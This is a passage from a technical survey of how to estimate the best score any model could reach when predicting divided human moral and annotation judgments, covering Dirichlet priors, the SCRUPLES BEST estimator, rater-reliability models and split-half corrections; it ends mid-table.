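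Shrinkage makes the posterior means vary less across the dataset than the true splits do. In this example, their standard deviation is only 17 points. Treating a posterior mean as the true split also makes items look more divided than they are. For a 4–1 vote under Beta(2, 2), using the posterior mean of 0.67 gives p(1 − p) = 0.222, while averaging p(1 − p) over the full posterior gives 0.200. Any floor should therefore be averaged over the posterior, as Lourie and colleagues' BEST estimator does.

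A fit can also go badly wrong without any obvious sign. Pandita and colleagues fitted Dirichlet priors to several datasets, using a close relative of maximum likelihood. One dataset contains 2,000 tweets about work, each labelled by five raters. For a question with five possible answers, its fitted prior has a total weight of about 1,470, compared with about 3 for toxicity ratings and 9 for offensiveness ratings in other datasets. With a weight of 1,470, five unanimous votes for the rarest answer would raise its estimated share only from 2.4% to 2.8%. Taken literally, the fit means that the tweets hardly differ in how people would label them and that nearly all the variation in votes is chance.

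That may be true, or the fitting procedure may have kept pushing the parameters towards larger values. Pandita and colleagues' measure of fit can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because it compares only the average share of each answer, and multiplying every parameter by ten leaves those averages unchanged. A better check is to simulate votes from the fitted prior and compare the number of unanimous items with the number in the real data.

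### Choosing a prior

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) or a Dirichlet with every parameter equal to 1. It adds one imaginary vote for each possible verdict, so its weight grows with the number of options. In the story of the salesman, all seven commenters blamed the other party. With five possible verdicts, a uniform prior adds five imaginary votes, so the estimate for "the other party is wrong" falls to 67% and each of the other verdicts gets 8%. That includes "more information needed", which makes up only 2% of the forum's judgments. If the five imaginary votes were shared out in proportion to the forum's usual verdicts, the estimates would be 81% for "the other party is wrong" and 1% for "more information needed".

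The Jeffreys prior, which sets each parameter to 0.5, is popular with statisticians because it gives consistent results whether the researcher works with shares, odds or another scale. It shrinks estimates less than the uniform prior, but it is far from neutral about moral opinion because it implies at least 90% agreement on 41% of items. Both fixed priors are reasonable when a study has too few items to fit a prior, and reporting results under both shows how much the choice matters.

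With several hundred items or more, a fitted prior is usually better. As Lourie and colleagues note, the method assumes that raters are independent, that population splits roughly follow a Dirichlet distribution, and that the number of votes an item gets does not depend on the verdicts. The last assumption is doubtful on a forum, where a provocative story may attract both more votes and more lopsided ones. Empirical Bayes also treats the fitted prior as exactly known, so it understates the uncertainty in a small study.

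#### Clear and divisive cases under one prior

Many moral datasets mix cases that almost everyone judges the same way with real dilemmas, and a single Beta distribution describes such a mixture poorly. For example, a large dataset with five raters per item might contain equal numbers of items where the population splits 50/50 and items where it splits 98/2, with "acceptable" and "wrong" equally often the majority view on the 98/2 items. The maximum likelihood fit would be about Beta(0.55, 0.55).

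| Items | True squared-error floor | Floor estimated with one fitted prior |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive (50/50) | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Clear (98/2) | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.027 | 0.027 |

*Effect of pooling clear and divisive items (arithmetic).*

The estimated floor is right overall, but too low for the divisive cases and too high for the clear ones. On the divisive cases, even the oracle would exceed the estimated floor by a third, which would look like evidence that models fail on hard moral questions. On the clear cases, a model that put 87% on a verdict held by 98% of people would score no worse than the estimated floor. A study that reports controversial and uncontroversial cases separately, as many do, would therefore draw a wrong conclusion about each.

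A mixture prior avoids this problem by combining several Dirichlet distributions, weighted by how well each predicts the item's votes. In the example, a 4–1 vote comes from a divisive item 77% of the time, so the best estimate of the population share choosing the majority answer is 0.61, compared with 0.75 under the single prior.

However, five raters per case are too few to fit a complex model. Only six vote counts are possible, and their frequencies can determine at most five parameters, which is how many a mixture of two Beta distributions has. A more complex model also matters much less for averages over a whole dataset than for estimates of single items or subgroups. When Lourie and colleagues simulated data from a mixture but fitted a single Dirichlet, their estimate of the oracle's average cross-entropy was off by only 0.4%.

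#### Priors that use the content of an item

Another way to handle a mixed dataset is to give each kind of item its own prior, for example one per topic. Researchers have to define these groups without looking at the votes. If they sort items into "clear" and "divisive" by whether the raters agreed, 17% of 70/30 acts with five raters will land in the clear group by chance, and the floors for those acts will be too low.

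A language model can do the same thing more finely. *SCRUPLES* includes a classifier that reads a story and outputs Dirichlet parameters instead of a single set of probabilities. An ordinary classifier that gives 50% might be predicting an even split or might be uncertain about the split, and the Dirichlet's weight distinguishes the two. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) similarly trains a model to predict the whole posterior from an image before anyone has voted on its label.

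The benefit for moral stories was modest. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, training the RoBERTa language model on majority labels gave a cross-entropy of 1.043. The Dirichlet version and a version trained on plain vote shares both scored 1.027, which suggests that the improvement came from using all the votes. The approach also risks circularity, because an estimate of human opinion based partly on one language model's predictions will favour other models that make the same mistakes. A text-based prior is therefore safer for filling in items with very few votes than for deciding whether language models match people.

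### Models that also estimate each rater's reliability

The Dirichlet-multinomial model treats all raters as interchangeable. Researchers who want to give careless raters less influence often use models that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. These models assume that each item has one true label. Each rater has a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The algorithm estimates the labels and the error rates together, so raters who often agree with the inferred labels gain influence over them. A related model called MACE assumes that a rater either gives the true label or answers from a personal habit, such as always clicking "no". Lourie and colleagues used MACE to vet the workers who compared pairs of actions for them.

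*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used a Dawid-Skene model to compare how language models and people judge whether a text expresses each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The human labels, more than 250,000 in all, came from 23 trained annotators who marked tweets, 6 who marked Reddit comments, and 654 online workers who marked news passages. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick labelled the same texts.

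The Dirichlet priors in this study describe how common each label is and how accurate each rater is, not how the population divides on a text. For a yes-or-no label, the prior mean for a rater's accuracy is 80%. Skorski and Landowska added one language model at a time as an extra annotator, fitted the model to all the labels, and ranked the annotators by balanced accuracy, which is the average of an annotator's accuracy on texts that express the value and their accuracy on texts that don't.

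The language models averaged between 82% and 84% on each of the three collections, compared with 63% to 72% for people, and typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19% of the values that were present, while the average person missed 53%. They also marked absent values as present slightly more often, at 16% against 10%. They did worse on the broader question of whether a text has any moral content, where the three models ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles on Twitter and two of them ranked at the 14th on Reddit. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, ranked near the middle on three of the five values in the news passages.

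The rankings depend on the inferred true labels, which the language model helps to determine. The news passages have only about 1.3 human labels each, so an added language model supplies over 40% of the evidence about the right answer. The models' lead over people is also largest on these passages. Skorski and Landowska attribute the lead to people overlooking moral content, and an independent expert agreed with the models on most of the posts they selected. But they selected posts where a model had found much more moral content than people had, so we can't tell from these how often the models were wrong elsewhere.

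#### Moral minorities as unreliable raters

Assuming one true label is reasonable when raters judge whether a text mentions fairness, but much harder to defend when they judge whether an act is wrong. Suppose five raters, each 80% accurate, split four to one on an act, with both verdicts equally likely beforehand. The Dawid-Skene model gives a 98.5% probability that the majority's verdict is correct, which doesn't mean that 98.5% of people hold it. With 100 raters from a population split 70/30, the probability would be practically 100%, although 30% of people still disagree. Using these probabilities, or "soft labels", as the human split would penalise an AI model for representing the dissenters.

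The reliability scores have a similar problem. A careful rater who rejects the majority view on 30% of cases agrees with it 70% of the time, and so does an inattentive rater who flips a coin on 60% of cases and follows the majority on the rest. If agreement is the only evidence, both raters get the same score and lose influence.

*NUTMEG* tests this in simulations with 150 raters, five labels per item and a minority group of 20%. As the two groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods, including Dawid-Skene and MACE, got steadily worse at recovering the minority's view but stayed accurate about the majority's. MACE's reliability scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.81 for the *NUTMEG* method, which estimates a separate label for each group. But the method only works if each rater's group is known, and it assumes that everyone in a group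 agrees unless they are careless. Moral disagreement may not fit that assumption. Lourie and colleagues asked 1,000 extra workers about 20 pairs of actions, and a model that explained their answers by a few hidden traits left much of the variation unexplained.

Raters' differences seem to be more than noise. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained a classifier on the tweet collection that Skorski and Landowska used. Adding a component for each annotator's habits raised its score for predicting individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8 on a 100-point scale, though some of that gain could come from annotators who consistently misread the instructions. Ren and colleagues also found clusters of annotators with few or no labelled tweets in common between clusters, which makes it hard to compare reliability across them. In Skorski and Landowska's fits, the language model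 labelled every tweet, so it may have been the main link between those clusters.

A compromise is to keep a full opinion split for each item and let raters differ only in how often they answer seriously. *GPM* (2020) does this. With probability $\epsilon$, a rater's answer is a draw from the item's split, and otherwise it comes from that rater's irregular habits:

$$P(\text{rater gives verdict } j) = \epsilon\, p_j + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_j$$

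Here $\pi_j$ is how often the rater gives verdict j when not answering seriously. This model can allow for careless answers without assuming that everyone else agrees, but it requires many judgments from each rater. It could still misclassify a person with strict moral views, who calls nearly everything wrong, as someone who clicks the same button every time.

Results from real careless raters suggest caution about all such scores. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and two agreement-based methods on two datasets where other checks had already identified the bad raters (19 of 123 and 40 of 207). Many bad raters were statistically indistinguishable from good ones, and those who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers rather than random ones. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of bad raters. Once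 the methods had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters.

When estimating a population split, it is better to exclude careless raters using evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as test questions with obvious answers or the time they spend on each item. The remaining raters can then count equally in the Dirichlet-multinomial model.

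## Estimating the best score any model could reach

After fitting a prior, researchers can estimate how well the oracle would have scored on their data without knowing the oracle's answers. Lourie and colleagues published a method for this in 2020, called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). It needs only the vote counts and a scoring rule, and works in three steps.

1. Define the oracle for the chosen score. For cross-entropy, the oracle predicts the population split of each item. For accuracy and similar scores, which need a single verdict, it names the most popular verdict in the population.
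2. Fit one Dirichlet prior to the votes on all the items.
3. Add each item's votes to the prior to get its posterior, draw a possible population split from it, and score that split against the votes as if it were a model's prediction. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

In symbols, with Y for the votes, $\hat\alpha$ for the fitted prior and $\ell$ for the score, the estimate is $E_{p \mid Y,\hat\alpha}[\ell(p,Y)]$. For cross-entropy against the vote shares (also called soft labels), over n items, this becomes

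$$\text{BEST} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\;E\left[\ln p_{ij}\mid Y_i,\hat\alpha\right]$$

The published formula leaves out the minus sign and the division by n. Cross-entropy doesn't need the random draws, because the average logarithm has an exact value. If there are two verdicts and the posterior is Beta(a, b) with whole numbers a and b, then

$$E[\ln p] = -\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{a+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{a+b-1}\right)$$

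### Three dilemmas by hand

The Reddit stories described earlier make up the Anecdotes part of *SCRUPLES*. The other part, Dilemmas, has 10,000 randomly matched pairs of actions taken from the story titles. Five crowd workers marked the less ethical action in each pair. For the development and test sets, Lourie and colleagues collected five more judgments per pair to estimate human performance.

In one pair, all five workers thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. In another, three of the five thought that making a roommate pay for shared food was worse than being hurt by a friend's abortion. In a third, 80% of the raters thought that being mad at a boyfriend was worse than posting amateur work to a piano forum.

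Suppose the fitted prior is Beta(2, 2). A four-to-one vote gives a posterior of Beta(6, 3), so the expected log probability is −(1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = −0.435 for the majority answer and −1.218 for the minority answer. The oracle's expected cross-entropy on these votes is 0.8 × 0.435 + 0.2 × 1.218 = 0.591.

| Votes | Posterior | Oracle's expected cross-entropy | Cross-entropy of a model that copies the votes |
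|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Beta(7, 2) | 0.268 | 0 |
| 4–1 | Beta(6, 3) | 0.591 | 0.500 |
| 3–2 | Beta(5, 4) | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| Average | | 0.531 | 0.391 |

*BEST for three items with five raters each (arithmetic).*

A model that answers 50/50 on the 3–2 item scores 0.693, which beats the "best possible" 0.735. This can happen because the oracle's predictions don't depend on how the votes fell. Some of the population splits that could have produced a 3–2 vote favour the other action, and an oracle that predicted one of those would score badly on this item. These losses balance out only over a whole dataset. If the five-rater votes really come from a Beta(2, 2) population, 21% of items will be unanimous, 36% will split 4–1 and 43% will split 3–2. Weighted by those shares, the three BEST scores average 0.583, which equals the average entropy of the population splits.

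BEST is therefore a ceiling for a whole set of items, not for each item. It also fails when a researcher selects items by how raters voted on them. If a study reports its 3–2 items separately as "controversial cases", a model that always answers 50/50 will beat the ceiling on them.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, where they could calculate the oracle's true score and compare it with the estimate.

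| Simulation | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes like those in Anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three raters per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Population splits from a mixture of Dirichlets | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

*Relative error of the estimate in each simulation, from Lourie and colleagues.*

F1 measures how well a model identifies a particular verdict. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of items with that verdict that it finds). Macro F1 averages F1 equally over all verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. This is probably why macro F1 had the largest error with three raters, since a verdict that 2% of people choose rarely appears among three votes.

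These errors are small. An error of 3.1% would move a ceiling of 0.707 by about 0.02. But the first two simulations drew population splits from a single Dirichlet, as BEST assumes, and raters voted independently in all three. The simulations show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but they don't test whether forum votes meet those assumptions.

### The published scores

Lourie and colleagues trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on both datasets. Before scoring each model, they used the development set to adjust its overall confidence, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes overconfidence.

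| | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Anecdotes: macro F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each verdict | 1.609 | n/a | 0.693 | n/a |
| BERT | 1.086 | 0.216 | 0.606 | 0.720 |
| RoBERTa | 1.046 | 0.305 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet output | 1.030 | 0.302 | 0.566 | 0.783 |
| Human | n/a | 0.490 | n/a | 0.804 |
| BEST | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.498 | 0.846 |

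*Test scores from Lourie and colleagues. Lower cross-entropy and higher F1 are better.*

On Dilemmas, the best model came fairly close to the ceiling. The remaining 0.068 nats is real error, because a model's excess cross-entropy is its KL divergence from the population. A model that predicted about 52% or 85% on every 70/30 dilemma would have an error of that size.

A simple check on the Dilemmas ceiling is to assume that every population split from 0% to 100% is equally common. The oracle's cross-entropy would then be 0.500, and it would predict the majority choice of five raters 84.4% of the time. Both figures are very close to the published 0.498 and 84.6%, so opinion on these random pairs seems to be spread about evenly from unanimity to a 50–50 split.

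The models did much worse on Anecdotes, where RoBERTa scored 1.030. Giving all five verdicts equal probability would score 1.609, but that is a very weak baseline because the votes are uneven. On the development set, 54% of individual votes blamed the other party and 30% blamed the author. Always predicting the forum's overall verdict frequencies would score roughly 1.13. RoBERTa improved on that by about 0.10, while the ceiling left room for about 0.39. Lourie and colleagues think the long stories are the main difficulty, because the same models learned the short dilemmas fairly well.

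### Why people score below the ceiling

Humans score lower than the estimated ceiling for predicting human judgment because a person gives their own opinion, while the oracle names the most common one. When people split 70/30 on an act, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority of five other raters 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the oracle. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues call human performance a "misleadingly low" target for ambiguous tasks. The human rows have no cross-entropy because a single verdict is not a probability.

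Several people voting together do better than one person, but they still fall short of the oracle because chance affects their majority too. If opinion on Dilemmas is spread evenly, as the ceiling suggests, one person would match the majority of five raters 71% of the time, and the majority of five new people would match it 78% of the time. The published human score of 0.804 is too high for one person, so it probably describes the five extra raters voting as a group rather than a typical individual.

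*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves an upper limit on how often the average rater gives the oracle's label, using only how often raters agree with each other. The limit is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs of raters, including each rater paired with themselves. The proof assumes that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If opinion is spread evenly, raters agree two thirds of the time, and the limit for five raters is 86%. The average rater would give the oracle's label 75% of the time, so the limit is loose with so few raters. It falls to 82% with 100 raters.

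### Later models on the same data

Newer language models have not clearly beaten RoBERTa, though the comparisons are poor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on the *SCRUPLES* data and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning it.

| Model | Dilemmas cross-entropy before training | After training |
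|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.669 | n/a |

*Results from Senthilkumar and colleagues. Answering 50/50 every time scores 0.693.*

Two of the three trained models did worse than a model that answers 50/50 to everything. Overconfidence probably explains much of this. Senthilkumar and colleagues don't describe a step like the confidence adjustment that Lourie and colleagues used, which can bring even a useless model down to 0.693, the cross-entropy of answering 50/50. On the piano dilemma, Zephyr put 98% on the action that only 20% of raters chose, for a cross-entropy of 3.20. GPT-4o put 99.8% on the majority's choice, but its cross-entropy of 1.25 was also worse than answering 50/50 because it left almost no probability for the minority. Senthilkumar and colleagues nevertheless say it excelled here.

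Senthilkumar and colleagues conclude that their trained Mistral model was on a par with GPT-4o, but they report its score inconsistently. The text gives 0.6699 and the results table gives 0.6999, and only the table's figure fits the percentage improvement reported beside it. They also present the BEST formula as their models' loss, although it contains no model predictions, so their cross-entropy may not be the same calculation as the one in *SCRUPLES*. For Anecdotes, they reduced the five verdicts to "right" and "wrong", so those scores can't be compared with the original ceiling.

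*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the stories with all five verdicts, using ten ways of writing the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy, 65.6%, when the prompt included five worked examples with short explanations. The best results from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were between 59% and 60%. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, and Gemini's ranged from 15% to 60%.

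They report no ceiling, cross-entropy or macro F1, but they do report a weighted F1, which counts each verdict in proportion to how common it is. Claude's weighted F1 of 0.680 can't be compared with the macro F1 ceiling of 0.707, because rare verdicts, which are hardest for models to predict, count for much less in weighted F1.

In *SCRUPLES*, the baseline that always names the most common verdict has a test macro F1 of 0.161, which implies that "the other party is wrong" is the top verdict for about 67% of the stories. If the stories that Thomas and colleagues used had the same mix, this baseline would have matched the best model's accuracy. The model was still learning something from the stories, since the baseline's weighted F1 would be only about 0.54.

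### How much the prior matters

With five raters per item, the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the prior. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with the three priors from the previous section. The last row assumes that population splits really follow Beta(2, 2), so the correct ceiling is 0.583.

| Votes | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.095 | 0.268 | 0.524 |
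| 4–1 | 0.588 | 0.591 | 0.646 |
| 3–2 | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Average over many items | 0.557 | 0.583 | 0.646 |

*Oracle's expected cross-entropy under three priors (arithmetic).*

Unanimous items cause most of the difference, because a few matching votes could come from a true split of 99/1 or 75/25. A prior that puts too much weight on consensus makes the ceiling too strict, so models look worse than they are, while one that puts too much weight on disagreement makes it too lenient.

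With a large dataset, the fitted prior should be much closer to the truth than these deliberately wrong ones, but with a small dataset it may not be. Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, an online calculator for the method, has an example with two items, whose votes are 3–2 and 0–5. It reports an accuracy ceiling to four decimal places, 0.7626, without indicating that the prior comes from only ten votes. Lourie and colleagues also released the code but do not plan to maintain it.

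*SCRUPLES* tests the effect of a wrong prior only in simulation, but *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* compares estimators on real data, using online comments each labelled for emotion by about three people. With seven emotion categories, the estimated lowest error rate that any model could reach was between 26% and 39%, depending on the estimator. Estimates of the share of one classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The paper reports the whole range and uses its cautious end to claim only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

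Using raw votes without a prior doesn't avoid the problem. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that, with two labels, estimating the lowest possible error rate from raw vote shares gives a result that is too low on average, or at best correct. For 70/30 acts with five raters, the best possible model would be wrong about a single new rater 30% of the time, but the raw-vote estimate averages 25%. The paper's upper bound on the bias is about 10 points here, and it shrinks as more people label each item.

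### How a model can beat the ceiling

A model can exceed the macro F1 ceiling without having more information than the oracle, because naming the most popular verdict is not the best strategy for that score. Suppose 800 of 1,000 stories are certain to be labelled "other party", and each of the remaining 200 has a 60% chance of being labelled "other party" and a 40% chance of being labelled "more information needed".

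| Strategy | Accuracy | F1, "other party" | F1, "more information needed" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the most likely verdict | 92% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Say "more information needed" for all 200 uncertain stories | 88% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

*Two strategies with the same information (arithmetic, using expected counts).*

The oracle in BEST uses the first strategy. The best answers for F1 can't be chosen one item at a time, because precision and recall depend on the answers to all the items. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice isn't optimal for every metric and say that it matches common practice. The ceiling of 0.707 on Anecdotes is therefore the score of one sensible strategy, and a model using a better one could exceed it. Cross-entropy doesn't have this weakness, because predicting the population split gives the best expected score on every item.

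A model that has seen the votes can beat either ceiling. Copying the votes in the three dilemmas above gives a cross-entropy of 0.391, compared with 0.531 for the oracle. This is a concern for *SCRUPLES* because its stories come from public Reddit posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with the verdicts in the comments below them. A language model trained on Reddit may have read some of those verdicts. Ushio and colleagues suggest treating a score near or above the limit as a possible sign that the model was trained on the test set. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings* applies a similar rule, and warns that the ceiling itself may be wrong or that the two scores may measure different things.

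Ushio and colleagues looked at a set of small photographs that one group of people had effectively labelled at full size and another group had labelled after the photographs were shrunk. The second group disagreed more because the task was harder. The lowest possible error rate estimated from their labels was higher than a model's error rate on the first group's labels, which the model hadn't seen. The estimate was wrong for that test because it came from different raters. The same could happen with moral cases if one group supplied the votes used to estimate the ceiling and a more careful group supplied the test labels.

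Raters who influence each other create the opposite problem, a ceiling too strict for any model to reach. If opinion were evenly divided on every story but everyone copied the first commenter, the votes on each story would be unanimous. The fitted prior would then imply near-total consensus, and BEST would put the oracle's cross-entropy near zero. A model that reads only the story can't know how the first commenter voted, so it can't do better than 0.693 on average. Some copying is possible on the Reddit forum, although the page shows the reply box above other people's comments. Some of the large gap on Anecdotes could therefore come from an overly strict ceiling. The Dilemmas ceiling should be less affected, because crowd workers don't normally see each other's answers.

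## Estimating the ceiling by resampling raters

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling without a prior by comparing raters. They split the panel into groups, leave out one rater at a time, or draw new panels from the existing votes. These methods need at least two votes on each item and are biased when K is small, but most of the biases are easy to correct. The calculations below draw each item's population split from the Beta(2, 2) distribution used earlier, unless an example gives a specific split.

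### Splitting the raters in half

A split-half comparison takes five steps.

1. For each item, assign half the raters at random to one group and the rest to another.
2. Calculate the share of "acceptable" votes in each group.
3. Compare the two groups' shares over all items, using the same measure as for the model.
4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.
5. Adjust the average to the size of the full panel.

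The adjustment matters because splitting ten raters in half produces two panels of five, each noisier than the full panel. On an evenly divided item, the halves' vote shares differ by 25 points on average, while the oracle misses the full panel's share by only 12. The average squared difference between the halves is exactly four times the oracle's squared-error floor, so dividing by four removes the bias. When five raters are split into groups of two and three, the divisor is 25/6, or about 4.2. For absolute difference, dividing by two gives a value within 5% of the exact floor for the 70/30 act, with either five or ten raters.

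If a study reports correlations, the adjustment is the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Here r is the correlation between the two halves. The result is the panel's *reliability*, the correlation expected between this panel and a second one of the same size. A correlation of r means that real differences between items produce a share r of the variance in each half, and chance produces the remaining 1 − r. Doubling the number of raters halves the chance variance, so the share from real differences becomes r/(r + (1 − r)/2), which simplifies to the formula. For a panel m times as large as each group, the formula is mr/(1 + (m − 1)r).

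Under a Beta(2, 2) prior, the average votes of two groups of five raters have a correlation of 0.56, so the Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of 0.71 for all ten raters. Under any Beta prior, the reliability of K raters is K/(K + s), where s is the sum of the prior's two parameters. This is also the weight that the votes get in the posterior mean. With five raters, splitting them into groups of two and three gives a corrected estimate of 0.55, close to the true 0.56. Dropping one rater to make two equal pairs gives 0.50, because that is the reliability of four raters.

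The same thing probably happened in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, which split each image's ratings into equal halves. The correlation between halves was 0.356, which the formula raises to 0.525. The square root of 0.525 is 0.725, but the published ceiling is 0.737. Equal halves leave out one rater whenever an image has an odd number of them, so 0.525 corresponds to about 6.9 ratings per image, while 0.737 corresponds to the actual average of 7.4.

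Some researchers avoid the correction by drawing two full-size samples from the same data with replacement. This can greatly overestimate reliability, because the same observation can land in both samples (*Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*). With five raters, the method would give 0.74 instead of 0.56, and with ten it would give 0.80 instead of 0.71. Even if the population were evenly divided on every item, making the true reliability zero, the method would give 0.56 with five raters.

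You can also calculate reliability from variances, without splitting the raters. In the earlier example, vote shares had a variance of 0.09, of which 0.04 was sampling noise, so the reliability is 0.05/0.09, or 0.56. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models describe concepts, used both methods on words with about 30 raters each. For abstract words, the variance formula gave 0.916 and 1,000 random splits gave 0.909.

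Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same person. Pairs cut from a single recording had about 37 judgments each but low reliability, because the share of listeners who answered "same" hardly varied from pair to pair. A set of moral cases chosen to split raters about 50/50 would have the same problem.

### Why the ceiling is a square root

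The correlation between two panels suffers from chance error twice, once for each panel. The oracle has no chance error of its own, so its correlation with a panel suffers only once. If the population shares have standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and the vote shares $\sigma_v$, then

$$\text{corr}(p,v) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p\,\sigma_v} = \frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_v} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

The numerator is $\sigma_p^2$ because the chance error in v is unrelated to p. The ceiling is therefore 0.75 with five raters and 0.85 with ten. *VIPBench* reports its reliability, 0.705, as the highest R² any model can reach. This is also correct, because R² is the square of the correlation, and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.84.

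Averaging even a few ratings makes them much more reliable. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, asked people how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a word. For words shown without a sentence, one rating had a reliability of 0.40, but the mean of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. Their language models' combined scores correlated with the human means at 0.73, or 80% of the ceiling.

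If the model's answers are noisy too, its correlation falls further. The general rule is called the attenuation formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{human}}\times\text{rel}_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the population shares and the model's underlying probabilities. Setting it to 1 gives the ceiling for a noisy model. With five raters per item, the ceiling is 0.56 for five model answers per item, 0.73 for a hundred answers, and 0.75 for exact probabilities.

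*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies the formula to neural networks that predict how authentic images look to people, and estimates each network's reliability from separately trained copies. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* derives the same result for brain scans and notes that the ceiling then differs from one model to another. A noisy model may therefore come close to its ceiling only because the ceiling is low.

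### How a model can beat the other half

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 imitate each of the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area. Before the 2026 survey began, they registered predictions for 22 new questions, including which ones would divide conservatives from liberals most. They later split the 1,161 people who answered the 2026 survey into random halves 1,000 times to see how well the two halves' results agreed.

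The two halves' estimates of the difference between conservatives and liberals had a correlation of only 0.35 across questions. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on answers from the 2024 survey had a correlation of 0.47 with a half-sample. Bafna and colleagues explain that a model can exceed the correlation between halves because its predictions have no sampling noise of their own. With a half-sample reliability of 0.35, a noise-free prediction can reach a correlation of about √0.35, or 0.59. For the full sample, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.52 and a ceiling of 0.72, while the model scored 0.56. These limits are approximate because the study used rank correlations.

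The study's main results table therefore mislabels the human-to-human figure as the ceiling, which makes some results look better than they are. For the difference between full-time workers and unemployed people, the two halves correlated at 0.55, and the original GPT-4.1 correlated at 0.51 with a half-sample. The model does predict a half-sample about as well as the other half does, as the study reports, but a noise-free prediction could reach a correlation of about 0.74.

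The result of 0.47 is also weak evidence that the model understood political differences, because it comes from 21 questions and a version fine-tuned on the 2025 survey scored only 0.09. A model can have a high rank correlation without matching the spread of opinion. The original GPT-4.1 ranked the questions well by average answer, with a correlation of 0.71, but a statistical test rejected its full distribution of answers on 20 of the 22 questions.

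When there are many raters, the ceiling can be far higher than a single rater's correlation with the consensus. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the same 140 samples of second-language speech. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39, and the correlation between one rater and the consensus was about 0.6. The ceiling was 0.99, so an automated scorer at 0.8 would beat a typical rater and still be well below the ceiling.

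### Leaving one rater out

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to hide one rater's vote, predict it from the panel's other K − 1 votes, and repeat for every rater. The average accuracy is a *lower bound* on the ceiling, because a few raters predict the hidden vote less accurately than the oracle would. Including the hidden vote among the predictors gives an *upper bound*, because each vote then helps to predict itself.

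Golan and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2022. They divided 100 people into ten groups of ten, and each group judged its own set of sentence pairs, choosing the sentence they would be more likely to encounter. For the lower bound, the researchers used the majority choice of nine participants to predict the tenth's choices. For the upper bound, they used the majority choice of all ten. They also scored the models on predicting individual choices, so the models' scores were directly comparable with both bounds.

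For pairs of real sentences chosen because two models disagreed about them, every model except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored significantly below the lower bound. For artificial sentences designed to make models disagree, every model except GPT-2 did. A score below the lower bound is clear evidence of a fault in the model, since nine ordinary people predicted the answers better, but a score above it is much less informative, especially if the panel is small.

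| Item | Oracle | Bounds with 5 raters | Bounds with 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
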